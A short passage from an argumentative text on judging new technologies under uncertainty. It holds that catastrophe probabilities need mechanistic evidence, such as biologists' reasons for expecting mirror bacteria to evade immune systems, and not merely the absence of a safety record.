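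An obvious objection to this method is that it could make every new technology look unacceptable, since anyone can imagine a disastrous rate for any invention, even one as harmless as the corkscrew. Refusing technologies also leads to deaths, and some of the refused technologies might have protected people against other dangers. The lack of a record is therefore not enough reason to give the higher rate a probability of 12%, or even 1.5%. Doing so also requires some evidence about how the technology could cause a catastrophe, such as the biologists' reasons for thinking that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems.
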